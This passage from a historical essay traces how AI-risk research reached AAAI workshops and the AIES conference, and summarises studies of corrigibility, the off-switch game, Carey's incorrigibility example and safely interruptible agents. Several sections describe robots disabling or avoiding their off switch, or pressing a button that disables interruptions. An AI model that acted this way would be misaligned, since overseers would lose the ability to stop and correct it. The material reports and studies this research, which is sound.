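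The exchange continued in print, one of the benefits Muehlhauser had expected from academic publication. In his reply, Yampolskiy thanked Walsh for encouraging him to write it, and showed that he had made nearly the same six arguments in a paper of February 2015, a year before the talk, while leaning towards the opposite conclusion. Walsh's objections were therefore not new to the people who worried about AI risk. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarised them and judged them "far from conclusive".

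### The closing panel

The day ended with a panel on the next steps in safety research. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, the field's main professional association, joined Soares, MIRI's executive director, along with Yampolskiy, Rossi, Conitzer, Ermon and Rubinstein. At AGI-Impacts, the organisers had mostly drawn on researchers who already expected general AI. Dietterich's participation shows that he thought the subject worth an hour's public discussion, but Conn did not record what he said, so it is unclear whether he agreed with MIRI.

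The panellists and the audience spent much of that hour on misuse by people, discussing how to make sure that designers use AI ethically and that nobody can hack a well-behaved system into doing harm. Someone suggested that AI could help people make better decisions, for instance by showing voters which candidate would best serve their needs. Others asked how voters could know that the AI's makers had not secretly designed it to favour one candidate. Judy Goldsmith, a co-author of the paper on teaching ethics, asked from the audience whether an AI should be able to feel pain, which led to a long discussion of whether anyone could or should build such a machine.

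## The third workshop and the conference that followed, 2017 to 2018

MIRI researchers wrote papers for the first two AAAI workshops but not for the third, held in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. The paper closest to their concerns was by four computer scientists at Berkeley, who took up the shutdown problem from "Corrigibility" and proposed a different answer. A year later, AAAI and a larger society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), started a separate conference on AI ethics.

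### San Francisco

Toby Walsh again chaired the organisers. AAAI's page for the workshop lists five others: Joanna Bryson, Judy Goldsmith, Benjamin Kuipers and two from Oxford, Paula Boddington and Miles Brundage. Brundage had written for the special issue that followed the 2012 Oxford conference and for both earlier workshops. The suggested topics, which would easily have suited a MIRI paper, included value alignment (giving machines goals that match people's), "safeguards necessary within AI research" and ways of measuring progress in AI, the subject of Brundage's Phoenix paper.

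AAAI lists ten papers in Technical Report WS-17-02, and they match the ten contributed talks. Three were about building moral principles into machines: one by Michael and Susan Anderson with Vincent Berenz, one by Vincent Conitzer and four co-authors, and one by Andrea Loreggia, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable. Four had titles about control or safety: the Berkeley paper, one by Alexandra Coman and three colleagues on "AI rebellion", one by Thomas Arnold and two colleagues on keeping systems accountable, and one by Shabnam Ozlati and Roman Yampolskiy on safety standards. Goldsmith and Emanuelle Burton wrote about teaching ethics for the third workshop running. Walsh proposed a "meta-Turing test", and Sander Beckers contributed "An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence".

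Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California gave the invited lecture, on using AI for social good. The day ended with a panel on value alignment made up of Conitzer, Stuart Russell, Matthias Scheutz and Walsh. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on it, although Soares had been on the closing panel in Phoenix.

There is little evidence of how the committee reviewed submissions, and no published count of rejections. *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Anderson, Barták and colleagues, 2017) has no report from Walsh and reprints the technical report's description instead. That description mentions sessions on a White House initiative and a New York University meeting, but neither is on the programme. The *Call for Submissions* (2016) for another workshop at the same conference set a deadline of 16 November and gave 30 November as the latest date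 for decisions. If Walsh's committee kept to a similar timetable, its reviewers had about two weeks.

### Why MIRI and FHI were missing

None of the ten papers has an author known to have been on the staff of MIRI or FHI. Yampolskiy, a former research associate of the Singularity Institute, had the closest connection. None of the papers' central ideas is known to come from an earlier forum post, whereas two papers in Austin and one in Phoenix had such a source. The Berkeley paper is the nearest to an exception. It starts from a problem that Armstrong had discussed on LessWrong, but its solution comes from the Berkeley group's earlier work.

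Nobody seems to have explained the absence. One likely reason is that the circle had better places to publish. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, on stopping a learning system without distorting what it learns, had appeared in 2016 in the proceedings of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established conference. Authors could also post papers on arXiv, a public archive, and MIRI had an online research forum with no deadlines. Still, the circle had supplied only four or five papers a year, so a few people's decisions could have produced a year with none.

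### The robot's three choices

Omohundro had argued that a machine with almost any goal would try to stop people from switching it off, which is what sceptics often suggest doing if an AI system misbehaves. Russell made the same point by saying that a robot "can't fetch the coffee" if it is dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what sort of robot would not disable its off switch.

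In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. U may be negative. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot tries to do as well as it can for the human, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once without giving her a chance to intervene, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
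- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A robot that doesn't wait has to choose one option for every possible value of U. It acts if the average value, E[U], is above zero and switches itself off otherwise, so it expects max(E[U], 0). A robot that waits for a rational human gets U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative, so it expects E[max(U, 0)]. The difference is what it gains by deferring:

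gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. There is a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, which makes throwing them out worth +10, and a 40% chance that she needs them, which makes it worth −12. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the robot whenever she needs the papers. The gain of 4.8 equals the expected harm that she prevents.

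The gain is never negative if the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof is a version of a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since waiting does at least as well.

The result depends on the human's reasons for pressing the switch. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6, so the robot would rather act at once for 1.2. Lightning is as likely to strike when the papers are rubbish as when they matter, so the robot learns nothing from it. Designers often replace a machine's uncertainty about its goal with the average, here 1.2. That makes no difference if the machine can't learn any more about the goal, but it can learn more when someone who knows the goal controls the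 off switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. In the table below, the owner makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate, whichever choice is right. The first column shows the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants the papers gone.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, 10% errors | Wait, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20 | 6.00 | 4.92 | 0.60 |
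| 99% | 9.78 | 9.90 | 8.90 | 4.89 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |

The unsure robot keeps deferring to the human until she is wrong about 44% of the time. The robot that is 99% confident stops deferring when her error rate passes about 1.2%, and the one that is certain stops if she makes any errors. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that this last result holds in general. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the child doesn't, so nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

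In their own model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β makes her more erratic. If β is 10, she lets the robot throw out papers she doesn't want 73% of the time, and papers she needs 23% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 3.3, and the gain from waiting falls from 4.8 to about 2.1.

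They also found a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much, on average, her probability of allowing the action increases when U rises slightly. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is unsure and when her choices follow her interests, and less when it has a strong opinion that she is likely to overrule. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumptions about normal distributions and this kind of error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local research meetings that MIRI supported.

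In the Berkeley group's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty about what people want was accurate. Designers could make it always defer by making it more unsure than the evidence warrants, but it would still have to decide what to propose, and a robot that has no idea what people want will propose useless things. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

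The game covers a single decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself. They also assumed that the human knows what the action is worth. A rational human who doesn't know this may press the switch at the wrong time. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2025) studied humans and machines that know different things, and found that letting them exchange limited information can make the machine defer less.

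### What came from "Corrigibility"

The Berkeley group took the problem, and the word "corrigible", from the 2015 paper by Soares and his colleagues. Hadfield-Menell began *The Off Switch*, whose slides are on MIRI's website, with that paper's four-part definition. He then explained that making a robot indifferent to shutdown was not enough, because an indifferent robot has no incentive to keep its switch working. The lightning case gives much the same result as the 2015 paper, since a robot that treats the human as a random event is at best indifferent to waiting.

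The main change is that the Berkeley robot maximises the human's utility function instead of a fixed one of its own, and treats her behaviour as evidence of what that function is. In the Austin paper, the programmers wrote two utility functions and looked for a way to combine them. The Berkeley approach comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework the same four researchers introduced in 2016, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.

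The new design does well on those of the five conditions in "Corrigibility" that the game can represent. The robot has no incentive to stop the human from pressing the switch or to make her press it. It also has no reason to regret obeying, because if waiting was better than acting at once, the action must be harmful on average in the cases where she presses the switch. The fourth condition, about successors, doesn't arise because the robot can't build any.

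Soares and his colleagues had rejected uncertainty as a remedy, using the example of a machine that was certain of its basic goal. The Berkeley robot is uncertain about the goal itself. But someone still has to give it a range of possible goals that includes the true one, whereas "Corrigibility" was about machines whose programmers had made a mistake.

### From the workshop to IJCAI

*The Off-Switch Game* appeared again later in 2017, in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's leading conferences. Publication at an AAAI workshop evidently did not rule out a second, fully refereed publication, so authors could use the workshop to try out work in progress.

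The workshop doesn't seem to have changed the paper's content much. Hadfield-Menell's slides probably date from 2016, since they cite CIRL as a 2016 preprint. They already have three theorems, which correspond to the IJCAI paper's results on the rational human, the certain robot and the human who errs. The four put a version of the paper online in November 2016, more than two months before the workshop. The IJCAI text is almost identical to the version they posted in June 2017.

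The slides include a human who is consistently wrong about her own preferences. The final paper leaves her out and adds an analysis of the drawbacks of excessive uncertainty. It is unclear whether that analysis was in the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) published with the workshop. In their later acknowledgements, they thank funders but nobody who commented in San Francisco. The workshop gave them an audience of people who worked on machine ethics and a place in an AAAI Press volume some months before the final paper appeared, but any academic standing the paper gained came mostly from IJCAI.

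That standing belonged to the Berkeley group, but it also helped MIRI. Established researchers had studied the shutdown problem formally in a main-track paper and cited a MIRI workshop paper as the first step. This is better evidence of influence outside the circle than another MIRI paper at the workshop would have been. But the two groups did have ties. The Berkeley group's funders included the Future of Life Institute, which had also given Soares a grant, and the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell.

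### A conference of its own

On 20 September 2017, ACM SIGAI, the ACM's special interest group on AI, announced the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in *New Conference* (2017). The group's reason was that only people from many disciplines working together could deal with problems such as biased data, lost jobs and value alignment. Rossi chaired the AI part of the programme, the economist Jason Furman the jobs part, Gary Marchant the law part and Huw Price the philosophy part.

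The announcement doesn't mention the workshops, but many of the same people were involved. Four of the six San Francisco organisers (Boddington, Goldsmith, Kuipers and Walsh) joined the programme committee, as did Russell and Vincent Müller, the editor of the Oxford special issue. The printed AIES programme, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists six sponsors: DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The last two existed largely to reduce risks to civilisation, so people worried about AI risk helped pay for a conference that was mostly about other things.

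The conference ran from 1 to 3 February 2018 in New Orleans, just before that year's main AAAI meeting. It opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", which filled an auditorium at Tulane. Two participants reported in *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (Kuipers and Mattei, 2018) that registration had sold out at over 300 people, several times the size of a typical workshop. They wrote that the papers were "all over the place", often with little connection to one another, which reminded Kuipers of the young field of AI at IJCAI in 1973. The series held its ninth meeting in Malmö in October 2026.

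Reviewing was more formal than AAAI had required of its workshops. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) asked for complete papers of up to six pages plus references, and its call for papers listed "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" among the topics. Reviewing ran from 15 November to 15 December and was single-blind, meaning that reviewers knew the authors' names but authors didn't know the reviewers'. AGI-Impacts had hidden authors' names, but its committee had judged abstracts rather than complete papers. AIES authors could revise their papers after the conference, and those from fields that discourage republishing conference papers could choose to publish only a one-page abstract.

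The AIES committee accepted 61 of 162 submissions, or 38%, according to Springer Professional. Of these, 32 were talks and 29 were posters. The main track at AAAI (2018) accepted 938 of 3,800, just under 25%, after double-blind review. AIES was therefore a properly refereed conference, though these figures suggest it was easier to get into than the AAAI main track.

### The circle in New Orleans

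Two of the 61 papers have a clear connection with MIRI or FHI. One is *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which Ryan Carey wrote with MIRI's support as a reply to the off-switch game. He had ten minutes, including questions, to present it in a session on value alignment.

Carey asked what happens when the robot's idea of the possible goals is wrong. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest. The robot understands this in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

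The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because both of those numbers are greater than 1. It is still unsure about her preferences, but nothing it could learn about them would change its decision. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the human is someone who loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is below zero however she behaves. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the robot expects to do more good by carrying on.

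If the programmers make obedience automatic, the human can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the robot does something else. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the switch, the large losses return. Carey also tried a simple form of Armstrong's indifference, which failed if avoiding the switch brought the robot even a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

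Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had listed this kind of error as a subject for future work, and Carey did not dispute their theorems. A robot that allowed for programming mistakes would defer more than the one in his example. Carey answered that such a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which no real machine could compute. He seems right about what an off switch is for. People need it most when the rest of the design has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the design. He suggested that engineers aim for a machine that shuts down as long as one small, thoroughly checked part of it works.

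The other paper was "An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks", by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had handled the practical arrangements for AGI-Impacts in 2012. It is about the dangers of describing AI development as a race. It shared the best paper award, whose winners were chosen by the programme committee, which included Cave. He may well have stayed out of the decision, but the published rules don't cover how members should handle their own papers. The same difficulty had arisen in Oxford, when Müller reviewed articles by his fellow organisers.

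No forum post is known to be the source of either paper. Carey's is the less certain case, because a similar objection appears in "Problem of fully updated deference", an entry on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to create. The objection is that a machine that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to defer to them.

"Cake, death, and trolleys", a poster by Louise Dennis, Marija Slavkovik and many co-authors, was about test cases for machines that make ethical decisions. It has a more visible link with the earlier workshops. Dennis had been in Austin, where Armstrong took his main example from Eddie Izzard's sketch about cake and death.

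## What the papers and their authors gained, 2016 to 2026

People with ties to MIRI, FHI or their funders later used the work on AI risk from the Oxford and AAAI meetings, but so did researchers without those ties, in refereed journals and conferences. This suggests that the meetings partly kept the work in a niche and partly gave it academic standing. A paper's later use had little to do with how strictly its venue reviewed it.

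### Who cites "Corrigibility"

Citation counts can't settle the matter, because they include citations from colleagues and strangers alike. Riedel and Deibel collected Google Scholar totals for nearly everything in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, their December 2020 catalogue of safety research. Their method didn't show when each citation appeared, so the totals don't separate early readers from those who came after the subject became famous. Their analysis also left out work from 2015 and earlier, including the Oxford and Austin papers. They warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper.

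According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average article on AI safety had 33 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general. A few heavily cited articles can produce such an average, so it doesn't show how often the papers from the one-day workshop in Austin were cited.

Several later papers start from "Corrigibility", including the Berkeley group's paper on the off-switch game. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, of the Australian National University, gave the subject a section in their 2018 survey, the *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The philosopher Elliott Thornley took up the shutdown button in a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi, of Carnegie Mellon University, tried to satisfy all five conditions from "Corrigibility".

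None of these authors is known to have worked for MIRI or FHI, but most had some tie to the circle. The Berkeley group shared funders with MIRI. Everitt and his co-authors thanked Sotala for comments. Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had close links with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good and funds much of the work on AI safety. Only Nayebi has no known connection. Four sets of authors are not a random sample, but they suggest that the paper reached people near the circle before it reached strangers.

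MIRI had announced the paper online in October 2014, three months before the Austin meeting, so people could read it without the workshop. The workshop gave later authors a more respectable source to cite than a nonprofit's technical report. *ShutdownMod*, an October 2026 paper on turning records of AI agents' work into shutdown tests, cites the AAAI volume and links to AAAI's copy.

Armstrong has not always been credited for his part in "Corrigibility". One draft left him out of its reference to the paper, and Holtman, who works on AI policy, pointed out in a comment that Armstrong had come up with the indifference methods.

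Publication also affects which ideas a formal survey includes. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, left out preprints and posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. It warned that this excluded a significant part of the field.

### What a survey took from the meetings

The *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which had three authors and appeared at IJCAI, cites at least eight of the meetings' papers besides the off-switch game paper.

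| Meeting | Paper | What the review uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (special issue) | Brundage | Disagreement over which moral theory is right |
| Austin | Soares and colleagues | Corrigibility, and agents that build other agents |
| Austin | Armstrong | Agents that influence what they learn about values |
| Phoenix | Taylor | Avoiding extreme optimisation |
| Phoenix | Sotala | A theory of human values |
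| Phoenix | Yampolskiy | Types of dangerous scenario |
| Phoenix | Abel and co-authors | A formal framework for machine ethics |
| Phoenix | Riedl and Harrison | Learning values from stories |

The Phoenix workshop did best, with five of its eleven papers, compared with two of Austin's fourteen. Brundage, Abel's group, and Riedl and Harrison had no known position at MIRI or FHI when they wrote their papers. The survey evidently does not treat the risk papers as a separate literature, since it puts Riedl and Harrison's work on teaching values through stories beside Russell's work on learning what people want.

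They also compared nine research agendas, some of which they inferred from recent publications. They listed corrigibility, or the related problem of interruptibility, for DeepMind, FHI, a Berkeley centre for research on AI control and their own university. The problem appeared in MIRI's agenda as "error-tolerance". So within three years of the Austin workshop, at least three groups besides MIRI and FHI were working on it.

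### Hibbard's forgotten prize

The same survey cites Hibbard's 2012 work on reward tampering and on why agents keep their goals. It does not mention him where it discusses how a machine might learn human values, the subject of his Turing Prize-winning paper.

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that the prize paper had enjoyed its "moment of glory" but had "since been largely forgotten". Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* prompted the comment. The book argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

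Hibbard compared his design with Russell's book point by point. Russell suggested that a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, as Hibbard's agent does. Russell imagined people watching films of possible future lives and saying which they preferred, while Hibbard's agent shows possible futures to simulated people. Both saw that it is hard to combine different people's preferences, and to deal with an AI that changes how many people there are. Hibbard called his own way of combining preferences "a hack", but thought no good theoretical answer existed.

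Hibbard's design matches Russell's less closely on shutdown. Russell's machine remains unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them stop it. Hibbard's learning agent starts out knowing nothing about human preferences, but then settles on the single program that best explains its observations. An acting agent that takes this program as correct has no such reason to defer. In 2019 Hibbard also described his agent as periodically relearning people's values, a question the prize paper had left partly open.

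Hibbard called the agreement "a form of vindication" and didn't claim that Russell had borrowed anything. Russell had come to these ideas through his own work. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng had published on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Hibbard admitted that not citing that research was a weakness of the prize paper.

Hibbard's paper had passed AGI-12's referees, appeared in a Springer volume and won a prize. "Corrigibility" appeared in a workshop collection with no known refereeing, yet researchers were still building on it eleven years later. Two papers prove little, but here the venue's formal standing was a poor guide to later influence. "Corrigibility" posed a small problem that other researchers could try to solve, whereas anyone who wanted to extend Hibbard's design first had to accept most of it.

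### Interrupting a machine while it learns

The circle's clearest route into refereed research was the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) conference, not the AAAI workshops. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind presented "Safely Interruptible Agents" there in 2016. In its announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) stressed the partnership with DeepMind and called the conference "one of the most prestigious in the field of machine learning".

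The paper is about what a machine learns from being stopped. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor, which earns 10 points if it gets through, or a longer route that earns 7. Half the time, people make it turn back partway down the corridor, and it earns nothing. If the robot learns from what actually happens, it will value the corridor at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and switch to the longer route, so people will have unintentionally taught it to avoid those who might stop it.

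Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, makes this mistake because it updates its estimate of each step from the action that came next, even if somebody forced that action. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the best action that was available. Where people stop the robot, the best action is still to go on, which is worth 10, so the corridor keeps its value of 10. The robot therefore keeps using the corridor however often people intervene.

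Orseau and Armstrong formally defined a safely interruptible agent, proved that Q-learning already meets the definition, and showed that a simple change makes Sarsa meet it too. As in Armstrong's earlier work on indifference, the aim was an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. But the proof about Q-learning depends on how an agent learns from experience, and it does not address the worry in "Corrigibility" about a machine that understands its off switch and plans around it.

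DeepMind researchers soon turned the idea into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). A simulated agent has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. It can earn more reward by first stepping on a button that disables the interruptions, but a safely interruptible agent doesn't use the button. Any researcher with a learning algorithm could run this test, whether or not they had a view about superintelligence.

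Riedl and Harrison, whose Phoenix paper was about stories, proposed a different solution in *Enter the Matrix* (2017). When somebody presses the button, the robot's inputs switch to a simulation in which it seems to keep working and earning rewards, so it never learns to associate interruptions with lost reward. Armstrong's objection in Austin to giving a machine false beliefs applies less strongly to a simple robot.

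This is one of the few visible cases of workshop authors from outside the circle taking up a problem associated with FHI. They were responding to the UAI paper, though, so it is unclear whether the Phoenix workshop influenced them.

### Shutdown and quantilizers ten years on

Nayebi presented the Carnegie Mellon paper on 27 January 2026, at a workshop on machine ethics attached to AAAI's conference in Singapore. It offers what Nayebi calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The design scores an assistant on five things, in descending order of weight:

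- whether it waits for a person's approval
- whether it keeps the off switch working
- whether everything it says is true
- whether it avoids irreversible effects
- how well it does its task

The weights have to be far enough apart that gains on lower items can't outweigh a loss on the first. Suppose the weights are 73 for the first item, 42 for the third (truthfulness), 41 for the fourth (caution) and 1 for the last (the task), which can score anything from −10 to 10. An assistant that acts without waiting loses 146 points on the first item, because its score there falls from +1 to −1. The most it could gain elsewhere is 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 20 on the task, a total of 145, so it waits.

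In "Corrigibility", Soares and his colleagues had combined two utility functions into one and found that the agent could exploit the combination. Nayebi also adds the five scores into one total, so the improvement comes from what the scores measure. Designers still have to define truth, irreversibility and a working switch correctly. Nayebi proved that if a system learns these measures imperfectly, the upper limit on its chance of failure rises in proportion to the error. No general procedure can decide whether a machine that an attacker has altered will remain corrigible.

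Nayebi also showed that a corrigible machine is not necessarily beneficial, because it may wait for the approval of someone who approves harmful things. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi had to assume that the human switches the machine off whenever its action would do more harm than good on average.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the conditions themselves. It replaces the button with any request to shut down and allows the right response to depend on the circumstances. It also drops the Austin paper's rule that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. The rule was meant to keep an agent from frightening people into pressing the button. Researchers now disagree over the definition, a sign that the subject has its own literature.

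AAAI's main conference has recently included a special track on AI alignment, so authors no longer need a workshop to present such work there.

Guidance for companies addresses similar problems, though often with a different method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes interruptibility one of its principles. Operators should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point and reverse its actions, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to put these controls outside the agent's reasoning. This approach is closer to Ryan Carey's call for a small, thoroughly checked shutdown mechanism than to Armstrong's attempt to change the agent's goals.

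Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, takes the other approach. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that a model may be mistaken or have flawed values. "Corrigibility" starts from nearly the same thought, that programmers may have given a machine the wrong goal, but the resemblance doesn't establish where Anthropic got the idea.

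The influence of Taylor's quantilizers is harder to trace. Developers use a mathematically similar method when they generate many answers from a language model and keep the one that scores best. With 100 answers, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was on a single try, which is the same limit Taylor proved for a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions. But this method is so obvious that developers hardly needed Taylor's paper to think of it.

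### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought

The most thorough outside appraisal of MIRI's research, by Open Philanthropy in 2016, covered none of the workshop papers. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent a refereed paper on theorem-proving software, an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy, two preprints about uncertain reasoning, and a new result on "logical induction" not yet written up. Four of the five were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove.

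Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote anonymous reviews. Daniel Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research programme. The staff and advisers then met for a day.

They found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the theorem-proving paper, which one reviewer admired, and Kosoy's draft, on which opinions differed. In discussion, the advisers suggested that the output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that the research would do much to reduce the risk, especially if powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

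Some of the judges already had connections to this work. Dewey had been a research associate of the Singularity Institute and had helped with AGI-Impacts. Two of the technical advisers, Christiano and Steinhardt, had spoken in Phoenix. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had come to the subject through one of Bostrom's papers. The academic reviewers' opinions are better evidence of what outsiders thought. One was enthusiastic about the general area but thought that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities".

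In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms mostly reasonable and suggested that its explanations might be weak, or that the importance of the results might be hard to judge "from the papers alone". Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither preprint was compelling by itself. He wrote that their value came from the attempt to combine them, which had led to logical induction. He added that MIRI deliberately looked for problems that fitted badly into established fields, because other researchers were unlikely to have solved the easy ones among them.

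That may be a sensible way to find neglected problems, but it doesn't work well for winning academic standing, because a referee usually sees one paper and has no long conversation with its authors. Muehlhauser had hoped that papers would save the staff some explaining, but these papers needed a lot of explanation themselves.

The reviews also did not cover logical induction, which MIRI considered its strongest result. None of the academics had seen it, because it had not yet been written up and MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Two years later, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* described the theory as "impressive". By then, Open Philanthropy had also renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

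Open Philanthropy thought MIRI deserved credit, apart from its papers, for being among the first to set out the problem of aligning an AI's values in detail, in public writing that dated back to 2001, ten years before the first Winter Intelligence conference. It also believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. If so, MIRI itself caused some of the low standing that the conference papers had to overcome.

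### A community studied from outside

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) asked how the field sustains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge the field's claims.

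Most of these activities already took place at Oxford on a small scale. Authors discussed drafts on LessWrong, FHI polled its own audience about when AI would arrive, and the Singularity Institute awarded a prize to someone it was recruiting. The article's account fits the early meetings well, but it doesn't show that the community's conclusions are wrong, or how much any one workshop contributed to the community's growth.

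A reader posted the article's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they drew three comments, one asking what the main point was, one with the poster's reply, and one about formatting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds in more detail. It takes seriously the article's findings about the field's reliance on trust and reputation, and its influence on policy, but objects that the article sets no minimum standards for research. It proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and let outsiders verify their claims. The misread column in Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet supports this proposal.

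Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the field's isolation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including AAAI's and AIES. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

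At Austin, researchers from the two fields had met in the same room and published in the same volume. A decade later they shared conferences but seldom wrote papers together. The division is less complete than the 83% suggests, though, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists. The study's data begin in 2020, so they can't show whether the early workshops brought the fields closer than they would otherwise have been.

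Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* looks at the reasons for the isolation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told the publication that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Krueger had earlier asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. Others interviewed found peer review too slow, since even the fastest conferences take about three months. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the research the article criticised.

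The organisers of a planned journal are trying to fix this. They wrote in *An alignment journal coming soon* that peer review of alignment research is "particularly fragmented", partly because some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers. FHI's committee faced the same shortage in 2012, and the meetings evidently did not create a lasting group of reviewers.

### Other reasons for the field's rise

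The meetings were a small part of what happened in AI risk in these years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in summer 2014. In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico. Soon afterwards it published an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which many leading researchers signed. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research that month, and the Austin workshop took place on 25 January. The dates alone don't establish which of these events caused the interest that followed.

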